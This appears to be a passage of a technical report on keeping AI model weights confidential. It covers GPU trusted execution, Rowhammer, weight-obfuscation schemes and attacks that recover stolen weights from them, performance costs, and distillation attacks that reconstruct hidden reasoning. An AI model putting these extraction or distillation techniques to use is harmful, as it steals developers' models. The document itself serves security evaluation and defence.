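
Rowhammer attacks repeatedly read the same rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card, where a single flipped bit could ruin a neural network's accuracy. GPUThor and other 2026 Rowhammer results also concern workstation GPUs.

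Those cards use separate graphics memory chips rather than the HBM in an H100 or B200, so the results don't show whether an attacker could flip bits in HBM. HBM could still be vulnerable, because it also stores bits as small electrical charges.

The attacker usually needs to run a program on the same GPU as the target. A sealed model's image runs only the developer's software, and NVIDIA's main confidential modes give each GPU to one virtual machine, so the usual form of the attack is blocked unless the recipient finds a way to run code inside the image. Developers should be more careful about any setup in which a sealed model shares a GPU with the recipient's own programs.

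The RTX PRO 6000 is a closer match because it too has separate memory chips. Encryption would make it hard for an attacker to change a stored value to a chosen one, but a flipped bit could still corrupt the model. NVIDIA says it encrypts the traffic, but that doesn't establish that the GPU would detect such a change.

### Why there are so few published breaks

Researchers have broken CPU protections many times, but they have published very few attacks on GPU confidential mode itself. Good design is probably part of the reason. Many CPU attacks need the attacker's program to share a cache or processor core with the victim, and a GPU assigned to one sealed model doesn't run the recipient's programs. The firewall also hides nearly all the control registers, and HBM is much harder to reach than a memory module.

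Lack of scrutiny probably explains more. Apart from the kernel module, the system is closed, and Nertney says NVIDIA began encrypting GPU firmware so that attackers couldn't easily search it for vulnerabilities. The encryption also hinders independent researchers. The hardware is expensive, and researchers could already defeat GPU attestation by attacking the CPU, so they had less need to break the GPU.

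A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that the GPU has a serious flaw, and a probability $d$ that researchers would have found and published it by now. If they have published nothing, the probability of a flaw is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the probability that a flaw exists starts at $p = 50\%$. If intensive study with a 90% chance of finding the flaw turned up nothing, that probability would fall to about 9%. It would fall only to about 44% after light study with a 20% chance of finding it. These numbers are illustrative, but the present situation looks closer to light study.

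Motivated owners can find flaws in NVIDIA chips, as happened with the older Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in its startup code that let owners run their own software before the signature checks. NVIDIA couldn't fix the chips it had already supplied because the code couldn't be changed. The H100 has different startup code, but that code can't be changed either. NVIDIA also added the H100's confidential features late in the chip's development, which is another reason for more outside testing.

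The absence of known breaks would be stronger evidence of security if NVIDIA gave independent researchers its firmware source code and documented the 1,042 exposed registers. Until it does, a developer should treat the GPU as largely untested against an owner with time and money.

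## Experiments with partly protected models on phones and ordinary computers

NVIDIA offers GPU confidential mode only on expensive server and workstation chips. Phones and most laptops have an unprotected GPU and at best a small CPU enclave, often with only about 128 megabytes of protected memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, over 100 times as much. The enclave could load the model piece by piece, but this is very slow. *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports that inference inside the enclave took 112 times as long as ordinary inference.

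Researchers have therefore tried protecting only part of the computation. The enclave holds a small secret, and the ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplication with disguised weights. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes partial shielding as the mainstream approach. Such a model isn't fully sealed, because its weights leave the TEE and their protection depends on how hard the disguise is to remove.

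### Disguising numbers before the GPU multiplies them

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced the basic trick in Slalom (2019). To run one layer of a neural network, a computer multiplies an input $X$ by the layer's weights $W$. Slalom's enclave adds random numbers $R$ to the input and sends $X+R$ to the GPU. When the GPU returns the product, the enclave subtracts $RW$, which it calculated in advance:

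$$(X+R)W - RW = XW$$

Suppose the input is $(2, 3)$, the random numbers are $(5, -1)$ and the weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The GPU receives $(7, 2)$ and returns $(13, 22)$. The enclave subtracts $RW = (2, 6)$ and gets $(11, 16)$, the correct value of $XW$. The GPU never receives the real input, but it needs the real weights. Slalom therefore protects the user's data but not the developer's weights.

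The enclave could instead add the random numbers to the weights, since $X(W+R) - XR = XW$. But $X$ changes with every prompt, so the enclave can't calculate $XR$ in advance. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) that if $R$ is a full matrix of random numbers, calculating $XR$ takes as much work as calculating $XW$, so the enclave might as well run the layer itself.

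Designers therefore use disguises that are cheap to undo. TransLinkGuard (2024) shuffles the weights with a secret permutation $\Pi$. In the example, swapping the two columns of $W$ makes the GPU return $(16, 11)$, and the enclave swaps the numbers back. In general,

$$X(W\Pi)\Pi^{-1} = XW$$

Other designs multiply each column of the weight matrix by a secret number, change a small fraction of the weights, or add a low-rank mask, which is a full-sized matrix built from a few secret vectors. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, undoing a mask built from one pair of vectors takes about 1,500 multiplications per row of input, compared with about 590,000 for the layer itself.

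### Amulet

Most of these designs send data back to the enclave at every layer, because the enclave has to undo the disguise and carry out the steps between multiplications. These transfers take time. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces them to two exchanges per inference, one at the start and one at the end.

1. The enclave attests itself to the developer's server and receives the decryption key.
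2. It decrypts the weights, disguises every layer with secret random matrices, and stores the result in ordinary memory.
3. When the user enters an input, the enclave masks it and passes it to the GPU.
4. The GPU runs the whole disguised model.
5. The enclave unmasks the result and returns only the final answer, without the model's confidence scores.

If $P$, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are secret invertible matrices, the GPU calculates

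$$(PXQ_0)(Q_0^{-1}WQ_1) = P(XW)Q_1$$

The two copies of $Q_0$ cancel, and the output has a new disguise that the next layer's weights are designed to work with. The enclave also subtracts a fresh random matrix from each input so that users can't learn about the weights through carefully chosen inputs.

The steps between multiplications are harder to disguise. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the disguise had mixed $-1$ and $3$ into their sum, 2, ReLU would leave the 2 unchanged, even though the $-1$ should have become zero. In Amulet, the GPU converts the mixture into a shuffled list of the real values, each multiplied by random positive factors. These factors don't change the values' signs, so the GPU can apply ReLU correctly and then mix the results again.

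Mao and colleagues tested 12 models on a laptop with an Intel SGX enclave and an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super. The models included image classifiers, BERT and four sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time compared with unprotected GPU inference | 2.8–4.8 times as long (about 2.9 for GPT-2) |
| Speed compared with running wholly in the enclave | 8–9 times as fast, for image models only |
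| Speed compared with two other partial designs, TEESlice and TSQP | 1.5–3 times as fast |
| Preparation for GPT-2 small | 4.5 seconds once, then 0.7 seconds per inference |
| Storage for the largest image model | Rises from 223 to 677 megabytes |

The language models, which matter most here, didn't fit in the enclave, so they couldn't be compared with fully protected versions. The disguised models gave the same answers as the originals in every test.

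In the GPT-2 tests, the model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, which takes only one inference per sentence. A chatbot runs the model once for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. If every token needed fresh masks, a 500-token answer would require about six minutes of preparation. A phone could do some of this preparation overnight, but the speeds in the table don't include it.

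Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the disguise is perfect, meaning that $I(W; O) = 0$, where $O$ is all the data available to the GPU and $I$ measures how much $O$ reveals about $W$. If this were true, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a thief. They argue that when the secret matrices are random, any set of weights could have produced the disguised ones.

This argument treats each layer separately and assumes independent masks, but Amulet's equations for attention, the central operation in a language model, reuse masks. Attention includes two weight matrices, $W_v$ and $W_o$, which Amulet disguises as $N^{-1}W_vS$ and $S^{-1}W_oN$. Anyone who can read both can multiply them:

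$$(N^{-1}W_vS)(S^{-1}W_oN) = N^{-1}W_vW_oN$$

The mask $S$ disappears. The numbers on the diagonal of the result have the same sum as those of the undisguised $W_vW_o$, so the GPU's owner learns something about the weights. A single sum is harmless, but a thief who knew a similar public model could use that model's weights to estimate $W_vW_o$ and try to solve for $N$. Each attention layer has several parallel parts that share the same $N$, which would give the thief several equations. Mao and colleagues did not test such an attack, so Amulet's security is best regarded as unproven rather than broken.

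### Attacks that start from a public model

Many companies build their models by fine-tuning a public one, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. A thief can therefore use the public model's weights as a close approximation of those hidden in the enclave.

Some early partial designs kept a few layers in the enclave and left the rest on the GPU without disguising them. They were meant to limit an attacker to sending inputs and seeing answers (black-box access) instead of reading the weights (white-box access). In 2024, Zhang, Gong and colleagues showed in *No Privacy Left Outside* that several of these designs fell well short of this goal. An attacker could fill in the hidden layers from a public model, then train the combined model on a small number of the protected model's answers.

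Disguising the exposed layers didn't solve the problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, noticed that shuffling and rescaling columns of weights leave their directions unchanged. For example, if a column in the public model is $(3, 4)$, fine-tuning might change it to $(3.1, 4)$ and the enclave might then double it to $(6.2, 8)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for two columns pointing the same way and 0 for columns at right angles. It is 0.9999 between the disguised column and the public original, but only 0.02 between the disguised column and an unrelated public column, $(4, -3)$. An attacker can match every column this way and undo the shuffle. The attack, called ArrowMatch, worked against five published designs.

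*Game of Arrows* also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each column $w_i$ before shuffling:

$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

This changes the column's direction, but all the columns now share a component along $v$. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a standard matrix calculation to find that shared direction, removed it from every column and matched what was left to the public model. They restored at least 99.92% of the columns to their original positions on six models. Their copies of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack needed no queries to the protected model and no training data, and it took 11.5 seconds on BERT.

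ArrowCloak came with an argument that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Liu and colleagues found that the argument only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like that problem. It didn't show that someone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, which a proof of hardness requires.

Zhou and colleagues attacked a wider range of designs. Their method, Collapse, compares at least four differently disguised copies of the same weights, which a device owner can collect as the enclave changes its secret keys. Changing keys regularly is normally good practice, but here it gives the attacker more copies to compare. After removing the low-rank mask, Collapse uses the public model to undo the shuffling, then fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the original amount of training data.

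An attacker with the real weights reached an average accuracy of 91.11% across ten tests, and one who fine-tuned the public model without using the exposed weights reached 62.51%. The protection was therefore worth 28.6 percentage points. If a stolen copy has accuracy $a$, the share of that protection lost is

$$\frac{a - 62.51}{91.11 - 62.51}$$

| Design | Disguise | Accuracy of stolen copy | Share of protection lost |
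|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 90.54% | 98% |
| TSQP | Rescales columns | 90.53% | 98% |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 90.59% | 98% |
| LoRO | Adds a low-rank mask | 90.63% | 98% |
| ArrowCloak | Rescales, masks and shuffles | 90.33% | 97% |

These figures come from one run of each test, on models with at most 1.54 billion weights that sorted text or images into categories. The tests didn't measure how well a stolen copy would generate text. But the five designs use quite different disguises, and all of them lost nearly all their protection. Xiong had reported that LoRO reduced theft to about the black-box level while making inference take only 1.49 times as long. Resisting the attacks its designers thought of is therefore weak evidence that a disguise is secure.

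A model trained from scratch would be harder to steal with these methods, because no public model would resemble it. Collapse could still remove the low-rank mask, since that stage doesn't use a public model, but the attacker would have to work out the order and scale of the columns another way. None of the experiments tested this case.

### Designs that answer these attacks

Building an ArrowCloak mask from more secret vectors makes theft harder. With 512 vectors, the copy of BERT that Liu and colleagues made in their attempted theft agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs, no better than guessing between two categories. But by their count, the enclave then did about as many arithmetic operations as if it had run all the protected multiplications itself.

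Zhou and colleagues propose a less demanding improvement that mixes both the rows and the columns of the weights. It reduced the average accuracy of copies made with Collapse to about the black-box level. However, they didn't adapt Collapse to the new disguise, and they make no general claim that the method is secure. Their prototype was also slow, taking about 900 milliseconds to run one of BERT's 12 blocks, of which the GPU's arithmetic took less than 5.

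Zhang and colleagues' proposed solution, TEESlice, separates public from private weights before training. The public part can stay on the GPU because it contains nothing secret, while the enclave protects small additional pieces trained on the company's own data. This addresses the underlying weakness better than disguising the weights does, but the developer must retrain the model this way. In Mao and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose by up to 4.5 percentage points for some image models and fell by up to about 3 for others.

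In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues say that existing disguises with security guarantees are slow and that the fast ones are insecure, and they propose a design intended to be both fast and secure. Researchers broke ArrowCloak quickly, so a developer should wait until outsiders have tried to break this design before relying on it.

Phones offer another option, because their AI accelerator is often on the same chip as the CPU. *ASGARD* extends the protected area to include this accelerator on existing Arm chips, and reports almost no slowdown. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) protects a language model with Arm's TrustZone, the TEE found in many phones. In both cases the weights can stay inside the protected area, so there is no disguise for an attacker to break. The developer relies on the isolation provided by the chip and its software, as with a sealed model on a server. For phones,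 this looks like a better approach than more elaborate disguises.

### Licensing weights to one device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a single-device licence for personal computers and office workstations. The device's security hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, identifies itself to the vendor's server. The server sends back a decryption key that only this device can unlock.

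The proposal controls who can unlock the file but not what the owner does afterwards. The device decrypts the weights and loads them into the inference software without saving them to disk, but the proposal doesn't require that software or the GPU to run inside a TEE. An owner with administrator rights could therefore copy the readable weights from memory and run them on any other computer.

The proposal also couldn't easily use the methods of disguise from the designs above, because they need an enclave that can run the developer's code for every prompt. A TPM can store keys and sign messages but can't run that code, and Apple doesn't let other companies run their code in its Secure Enclave. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors starting with the 11th generation, so newer Intel laptops lack the enclave that Amulet's tests relied on.

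The proposal includes no prototype or security test. The scheme is meant to work for models with up to 70 billion weights on personal computers, and larger ones on workstations. At that size, the weights could be valuable enough for someone to write a copying tool. The licence would still stop an employee from taking the file home on a USB stick, and that may be enough protection for a cheap model.

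### Which models and attackers these methods suit

The experiments support partial protection mainly for small models (up to about 1.5 billion weights) that do a narrow job, such as classifying images or text. A company might reasonably use it for a phone app feature if a leak would cost some revenue but wouldn't be dangerous. Partial protection would stop users who only know how to copy files, and slow down a competitor without experience in this field.

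Partial protection doesn't suit a model that someone is determined to steal. A phone app may have a million users, and only one of them has to succeed. The attacks are easy to repeat once someone has written the software, and most need no special equipment. A developer whose model would be dangerous if it leaked should keep it off personal devices.

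## Measurements of speed and cost

GPU confidential mode avoids the overhead of disguising a model's weights. With well-chosen software, it can slow the model by only a few per cent.

### One server with the protection on and off

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, changing only whether GPU confidential mode and Intel TDX were on. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company with an interest in reporting low overhead. They assumed the system was secure and measured only its performance overhead.

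The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer.

| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs | 2.8% and 3.6% fewer, in two sessions |
| 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% at most loads, but 6.5% for the worst mix of prompt and answer lengths |
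| 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% fewer |
| Training on eight GPUs | Steps take 11–13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third |

The MiniMax figures are medians of five runs. Most of the other figures come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training slowdown as 10–13%, but that range excludes their test with 8-bit numbers, which took 24% longer.

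Measurement errors can be larger than the loss being measured. A GPU sometimes stayed in a faulty state after an earlier test, and one early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%. Asad and Grunseid therefore restarted the machine before each measurement.

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication on a B300, a faster relative of the B200, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The overhead is low partly because the GPU's memory is left unencrypted, which might matter against an attacker with laboratory equipment.

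### The charge for each command

The CPU sends the GPU commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. In confidential mode, each command passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

They then wrote a small program that imitates one decode step, in which a model produces the next token for each of eight requests. The program has 36 layers with five multiplications each and one final multiplication, so it sends 181 commands per step. The extra charge should be

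$$181 \times 12\ \mu\text{s} \approx 2.2\ \text{ms}$$

But the measured time rose by 3.7 milliseconds, from 2.64 to 6.36. The calculation accounts for only about 60% of that increase, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

The added time per command probably varies with the set-up. An increase of 3.7 milliseconds is about 20 microseconds per command. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as the minimum, and they measured about 31 microseconds per command when the machine was configured for eight GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured about 19 extra microseconds on a B300, which would add 3.4 milliseconds to this step. A developer planning capacity should treat 12 microseconds as the best case.

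Software can avoid most of this overhead by recording the whole sequence of commands once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and having the GPU replay it. The GPU does the same arithmetic, but the CPU sends one command instead of 181.

| How the CPU sends the commands | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2.64 ms | 6.36 ms | 2.41 |
| As one recorded sequence | 2.50 ms | 2.59 ms | 1.04 |

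Programs that serve real models rarely record a whole step. vLLM, a popular open-source one, splits the recording at every attention layer and still sends about 185 commands per step, according to Asad and Grunseid. When they ran a 9-billion-weight model with eight simultaneous requests, its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. This drop corresponds to about 2.3 extra milliseconds per step, close to the total if each of the 185 commands adds 12 microseconds.

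A fixed delay causes a smaller relative slowdown when each step takes longer, as it does when the system serves more requests together or runs a larger model. An extra 2.2 milliseconds is about half of a 4.5-millisecond step but a tenth of a 22-millisecond one.

### Why unpatched software loses a third of its speed

The worst single-GPU results have a related cause. After each step, the GPU copies the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode the CPU has to wait for the copy, so the next step starts late and the GPU sits idle. At the highest load in the 34–39% test, the GPU was busy 74% of the time in ordinary mode and 57% in confidential mode.

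The fix is to have a separate thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program, wait for the copy. With this and other patches, NVIDIA's version of SGLang, another serving program, lost almost no performance on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid said in June 2026 that the main serving programs did not yet include the change as standard.

This makes the developer of a sealed model responsible for its speed. A recipient can't install a faster serving program, because the altered image would fail attestation. If the developer ships an unpatched image, every recipient could have to buy about 50% more servers.

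Yin and Wang found a simpler partial repair for vLLM, switching off the feature that tries to overlap the two tasks. On one B300, this raised output in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That is still about 9% slower than an ordinary machine, which would keep the feature on and produce 4,522 tokens per second. Yin and Wang describe the remaining slowdown as about 1% because they compare with an ordinary machine that has the feature off.

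### The charge for each byte between GPUs

Blackwell's encryption of NVLink traffic causes a further slowdown when a model is spread over several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that large transfers ran 11–18% slower and that a very small one took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Serving more requests at once doesn't reduce this slowdown, because more requests also send more data. With eight GPUs, the performance loss was around zero for up to eight simultaneous requests and levelled off at about 5% for 64 or more.

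Encryption is probably only part of the cause. Verma and Drean measured a fixed delay of 10–15 microseconds per small exchange on Blackwell and 9–13 microseconds on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink. Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off multicast, which lets the switch between the GPUs add up their partial results.

Splitting a model over fewer GPUs reduces the traffic between them. In the main test, four GPUs lost half as much as eight and still produced 94% as many tokens, so a recipient with eight GPUs would do better to run two copies of this model on four GPUs each.

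The loss is also smaller when answers are longer. A model processes the whole prompt at once, which sends a burst of data between GPUs, and then generates the answer one token at a time with little traffic. For 1,024-token prompts on eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers, though the second figure was nearer 3% in repeated runs.

Long prompts gave mixed results. Asad and Grunseid compared two models that wrote 256-token answers. One had its attention layers split between GPUs, and the other had complete attention layers on each GPU.

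| Prompt length | Loss with attention split (MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs) | Loss with attention not split (Qwen3.5-397B, eight GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

These tests had some speed-ups switched off. In the recommended configuration, MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs showed no measurable loss with 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that reading prompts causes most of the loss, because this workload has 16 prompt tokens for every answer token, while the one that lost 14.4% has four. The result comes from a single run, so a hospital that wants short summaries of long records should test that workload before relying on the 3% figure.

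### What other groups measured

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a 397-billion-weight model on B300 GPUs with patched software. The article's headline claim of 98% of normal performance, a 2% loss, is near the low end of that range.

Other companies that sell confidential computing published much worse figures. Yin and Wang, of Phala, measured losses of 13% to 28% with standard vLLM on a busy B300, mostly in single runs. Verma and Drean, of Tinfoil, found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to confidential mode. With standard vLLM and a very large model on eight B300s, the delay rose by 49% with 32 simultaneous requests and by 118% with one.

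These results are compatible with Asad and Grunseid's, because the software differs. But they show a particular difficulty for sealed delivery, because a cloud service can combine requests from thousands of customers, while a sealed model in one hospital may often serve only one or two people at a time. On unadapted software, those people would wait more than twice as long for each token.

Verma and Drean also found that training throughput fell by 18–32%, a larger drop than in Asad and Grunseid's tests. This matters less for sealed models, because their recipients usually can't train them.

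Older GPUs lost less speed in early tests. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported an overhead below 7% for most queries on an H100. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the H200, with the largest losses for short prompts and few simultaneous requests. Yin and Wang explain that communication overhead has stayed roughly the same while GPUs have become faster, so it now takes up a larger share of the time.

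A later H100 study was less favourable. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a percentage of the lower, confidential throughput. As a percentage of ordinary throughput, the measure used in the other studies, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The larger model also reached its maximum output at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. They advise keeping 15–25% spare capacity, which is a sensible starting point for a developer that hasn't tested its own software.

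### Running without a GPU

A confidential virtual machine can run a model on the CPU alone. This avoids the overhead of communicating with a GPU, but doing without the GPU slows the model far more than that overhead would. A model that uses all its weights must read them all from memory to generate each token, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate text.

Yin and Wang's B300 server has 24 channels of DDR5 memory, which can together deliver about 1 terabyte per second. A single B200 reads its own memory at about 8. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, could therefore write at most

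$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB/s}}{70\ \text{GB}} \approx 14$$

tokens per second for one user on the CPUs, compared with about 114 on the GPU. That is a loss of 88% before counting any cost of encryption. CPU-only protection is still reasonable for a small model. With 8 billion weights, the same limit is 125 tokens per second, faster than anyone reads.

### Loading the weights

Weights have to cross the encrypted link between CPU and GPU each time a sealed model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, or 125 for each of eight GPUs. If all eight load at the same time, this takes

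$$\frac{125\ \text{GB}}{10\ \text{GB/s}} = 12.5\ \text{s}$$

compared with about 2.4 seconds in ordinary mode. Elsewhere the paper gives 3.5 gigabytes per second for the same kind of transfer, without explaining the difference. At that speed, loading would take 36 seconds. Either delay is small beside reading the file, since storage that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would need 100 seconds to supply it.

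Loading can take much longer with software poorly suited to confidential mode. Yin and Wang loaded a 59-gibibyte model onto one B300 in 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and in 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. Confidential mode was on in both cases, so the difference comes from the loader and doesn't measure how much confidential mode itself slows loading.

### Costs outside the benchmarks

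Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. A lease requires repeated attestation, but the machine can renew the lease in the background while the model keeps answering. Some systems also let each user check the server. *OpenPcc* (2026) does this on an H100. Attestation is its largest source of added delay, but reusing recent results reduces that delay to a few milliseconds per request.

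Unplanned restarts are a bigger nuisance. According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), if the GPU's driver shuts down when nothing is using it, the session keys are lost and the GPU has to reset. Another wrong setting can be fixed only by resetting the whole virtual machine. After either mistake, the system has to attest again and reload the weights, and if the developer's key broker is unavailable then, the model stays off.

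Confidential mode also makes faults harder to diagnose, because it disables NVIDIA's profiling tools to prevent leaks. GPU timers become unreliable and can return negative durations. Serving programs often use these timers to choose the fastest way to do a calculation, so they may choose a slow one. With a sealed model, the recipient can't log in to investigate and the developer can't see the machine, so the developer may have to reproduce the problem on its own similar server.

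NVIDIA's reference design for Kubernetes supports only two generations each of AMD and Intel server processors and a few GPUs. One of those AMD generations is Milan, whose attestation keys are no longer safe. Production use also requires a paid licence from NVIDIA.

Sharing hardware is also difficult. NVIDIA normally lets an owner divide one GPU into as many as seven parts, but not in confidential mode, so a small sealed model that needs a seventh of a GPU must occupy all of it. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, a virtual machine that uses several GPUs must take every GPU in the server, so two developers' large models can't share a server. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines, with two GPUs each, on one B300 server, but the program that configures the connections between the GPUs ran on the host, and attestation didn't cover it. The recipient of a sealed model would control that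 program.

The most serious restriction affects models too large for one server. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with 2 trillion weights at one byte each doesn't fit. Servers normally exchange data by letting network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through both CPUs and the encrypted links. A fast network card can carry 50 gigabytes per second, about five times what Asad and Grunseid measured on an encrypted link. They didn't test a model spread over several servers, so their 3% figure doesn't cover that case. NVIDIA's Rubin systems, which extend the protected area to 72 GPUs, may remove this obstacle for recipients who can afford them.

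### When operating costs exceed lost speed

Suppose a server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, or $75,000 a year. Losing 3% of its output then costs $2,250 a year. If managing keys, release policies and updates takes half an engineer's time, and that half costs $100,000 a year, the recipient and developer would need about 44 servers between them before lost speed cost as much as the labour. With unpatched software that loses 37%, they would need only four. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest staff will cost more than lost speed for most small deployments, provided the software is well adapted.

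An outage can do more harm than a slowdown even when it loses less output. A 3% slowdown over a year loses 11 days of output, while a full day without the key broker loses at most one. But a recipient can make up for a slower model by buying slightly more hardware, whereas a hospital whose model won't start on a Monday morning needs it that day. For the hospital, a second key broker in another location is a better use of money than recovering the last few per cent of speed.

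## Experiments that learn from a sealed model's answers

Even if the TEE worked perfectly and no recipient ever extracted a weight or a key, recipients could still question the model they paid to use. They could train their own model on its answers, or keep rewording a refused question until the model answered it. A cloud provider watches for both, but the developer of a sealed model can't, because the design includes a promise to customers that the developer will see neither prompts nor answers.

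NVIDIA also offers its customers less dependence on metered APIs and predictable costs for high-volume work. Even with a better TEE, the promised privacy would still hide prompts from the developer, and flat pricing would still let a customer send millions of them without a larger bill.

### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, considers distillation authorised when it happens within one company or under a licence that permits it, and calls unauthorised distillation "adversarial distillation".

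The simplest method uses text alone. Someone collects prompts $x$ and the teacher's answers $y$, then adjusts the student to make those answers more likely, which means minimising

$$-\log p_S(y \mid x)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability the student gives to the answer.

A student learns more from each example if it also gets the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three candidate words raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The text contains only the word the teacher picked. The probabilities also show that the second word was a reasonable choice and the third was not. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 2 changes the probabilities to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the student pays more attention to the less likely words. Mohanty, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *DistilLock*, give the standard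 training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \cdot \text{CE}(y, q_S) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\left(q_T^{(\tau)}, q_S^{(\tau)}\right)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $\tau$. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two terms.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) also improves the text-only method. It trains a second network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student for answers that this network classifies as the teacher's.

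### What small experiments found

Many developers now hide most of the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is the most useful text for training a student model. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether hiding it prevents distillation. They used examples from an open model that shows its reasoning to train a "reconstruction" model, which writes plausible reasoning that leads to a given answer. They then sent 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, at a cost of $173.28, reconstructed reasoning for its answers, and trained a student with 7 billion weights on the result.

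| What the student trained on | Competition maths (MATH500) | Science entrance exam (JEEBench) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| Its answers and reasoning summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| A weak open model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
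| The own reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong open model | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| *GPT-5.4 mini itself, for comparison* | 91.4% | 85.1% | 66.9% |

The table shows that the answers still had some use with the reasoning hidden, but that the student gained little from GPT-5.4 mini. With R1's help, it reached 43.7% on the science exam, the same score as when it trained on R1's reasoning without any queries to GPT-5.4 mini. With only the weak model's help, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher in maths and science than with no training, but did worse in programming. Increasing the number of queries to 15,000 raised its maths score to 80.8%, but its science score rose only to 44.5%.

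*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a much larger jump. Training on reasoning from three commercial models raised the score of a model with 3 billion weights from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.43%. The model probably started so close to zero because it didn't yet know how to set out an answer, which it could learn from almost any competent teacher. On harder problems, the model trained on reasoning scored between 12% and 16%, against 11% with questions and answers alone.

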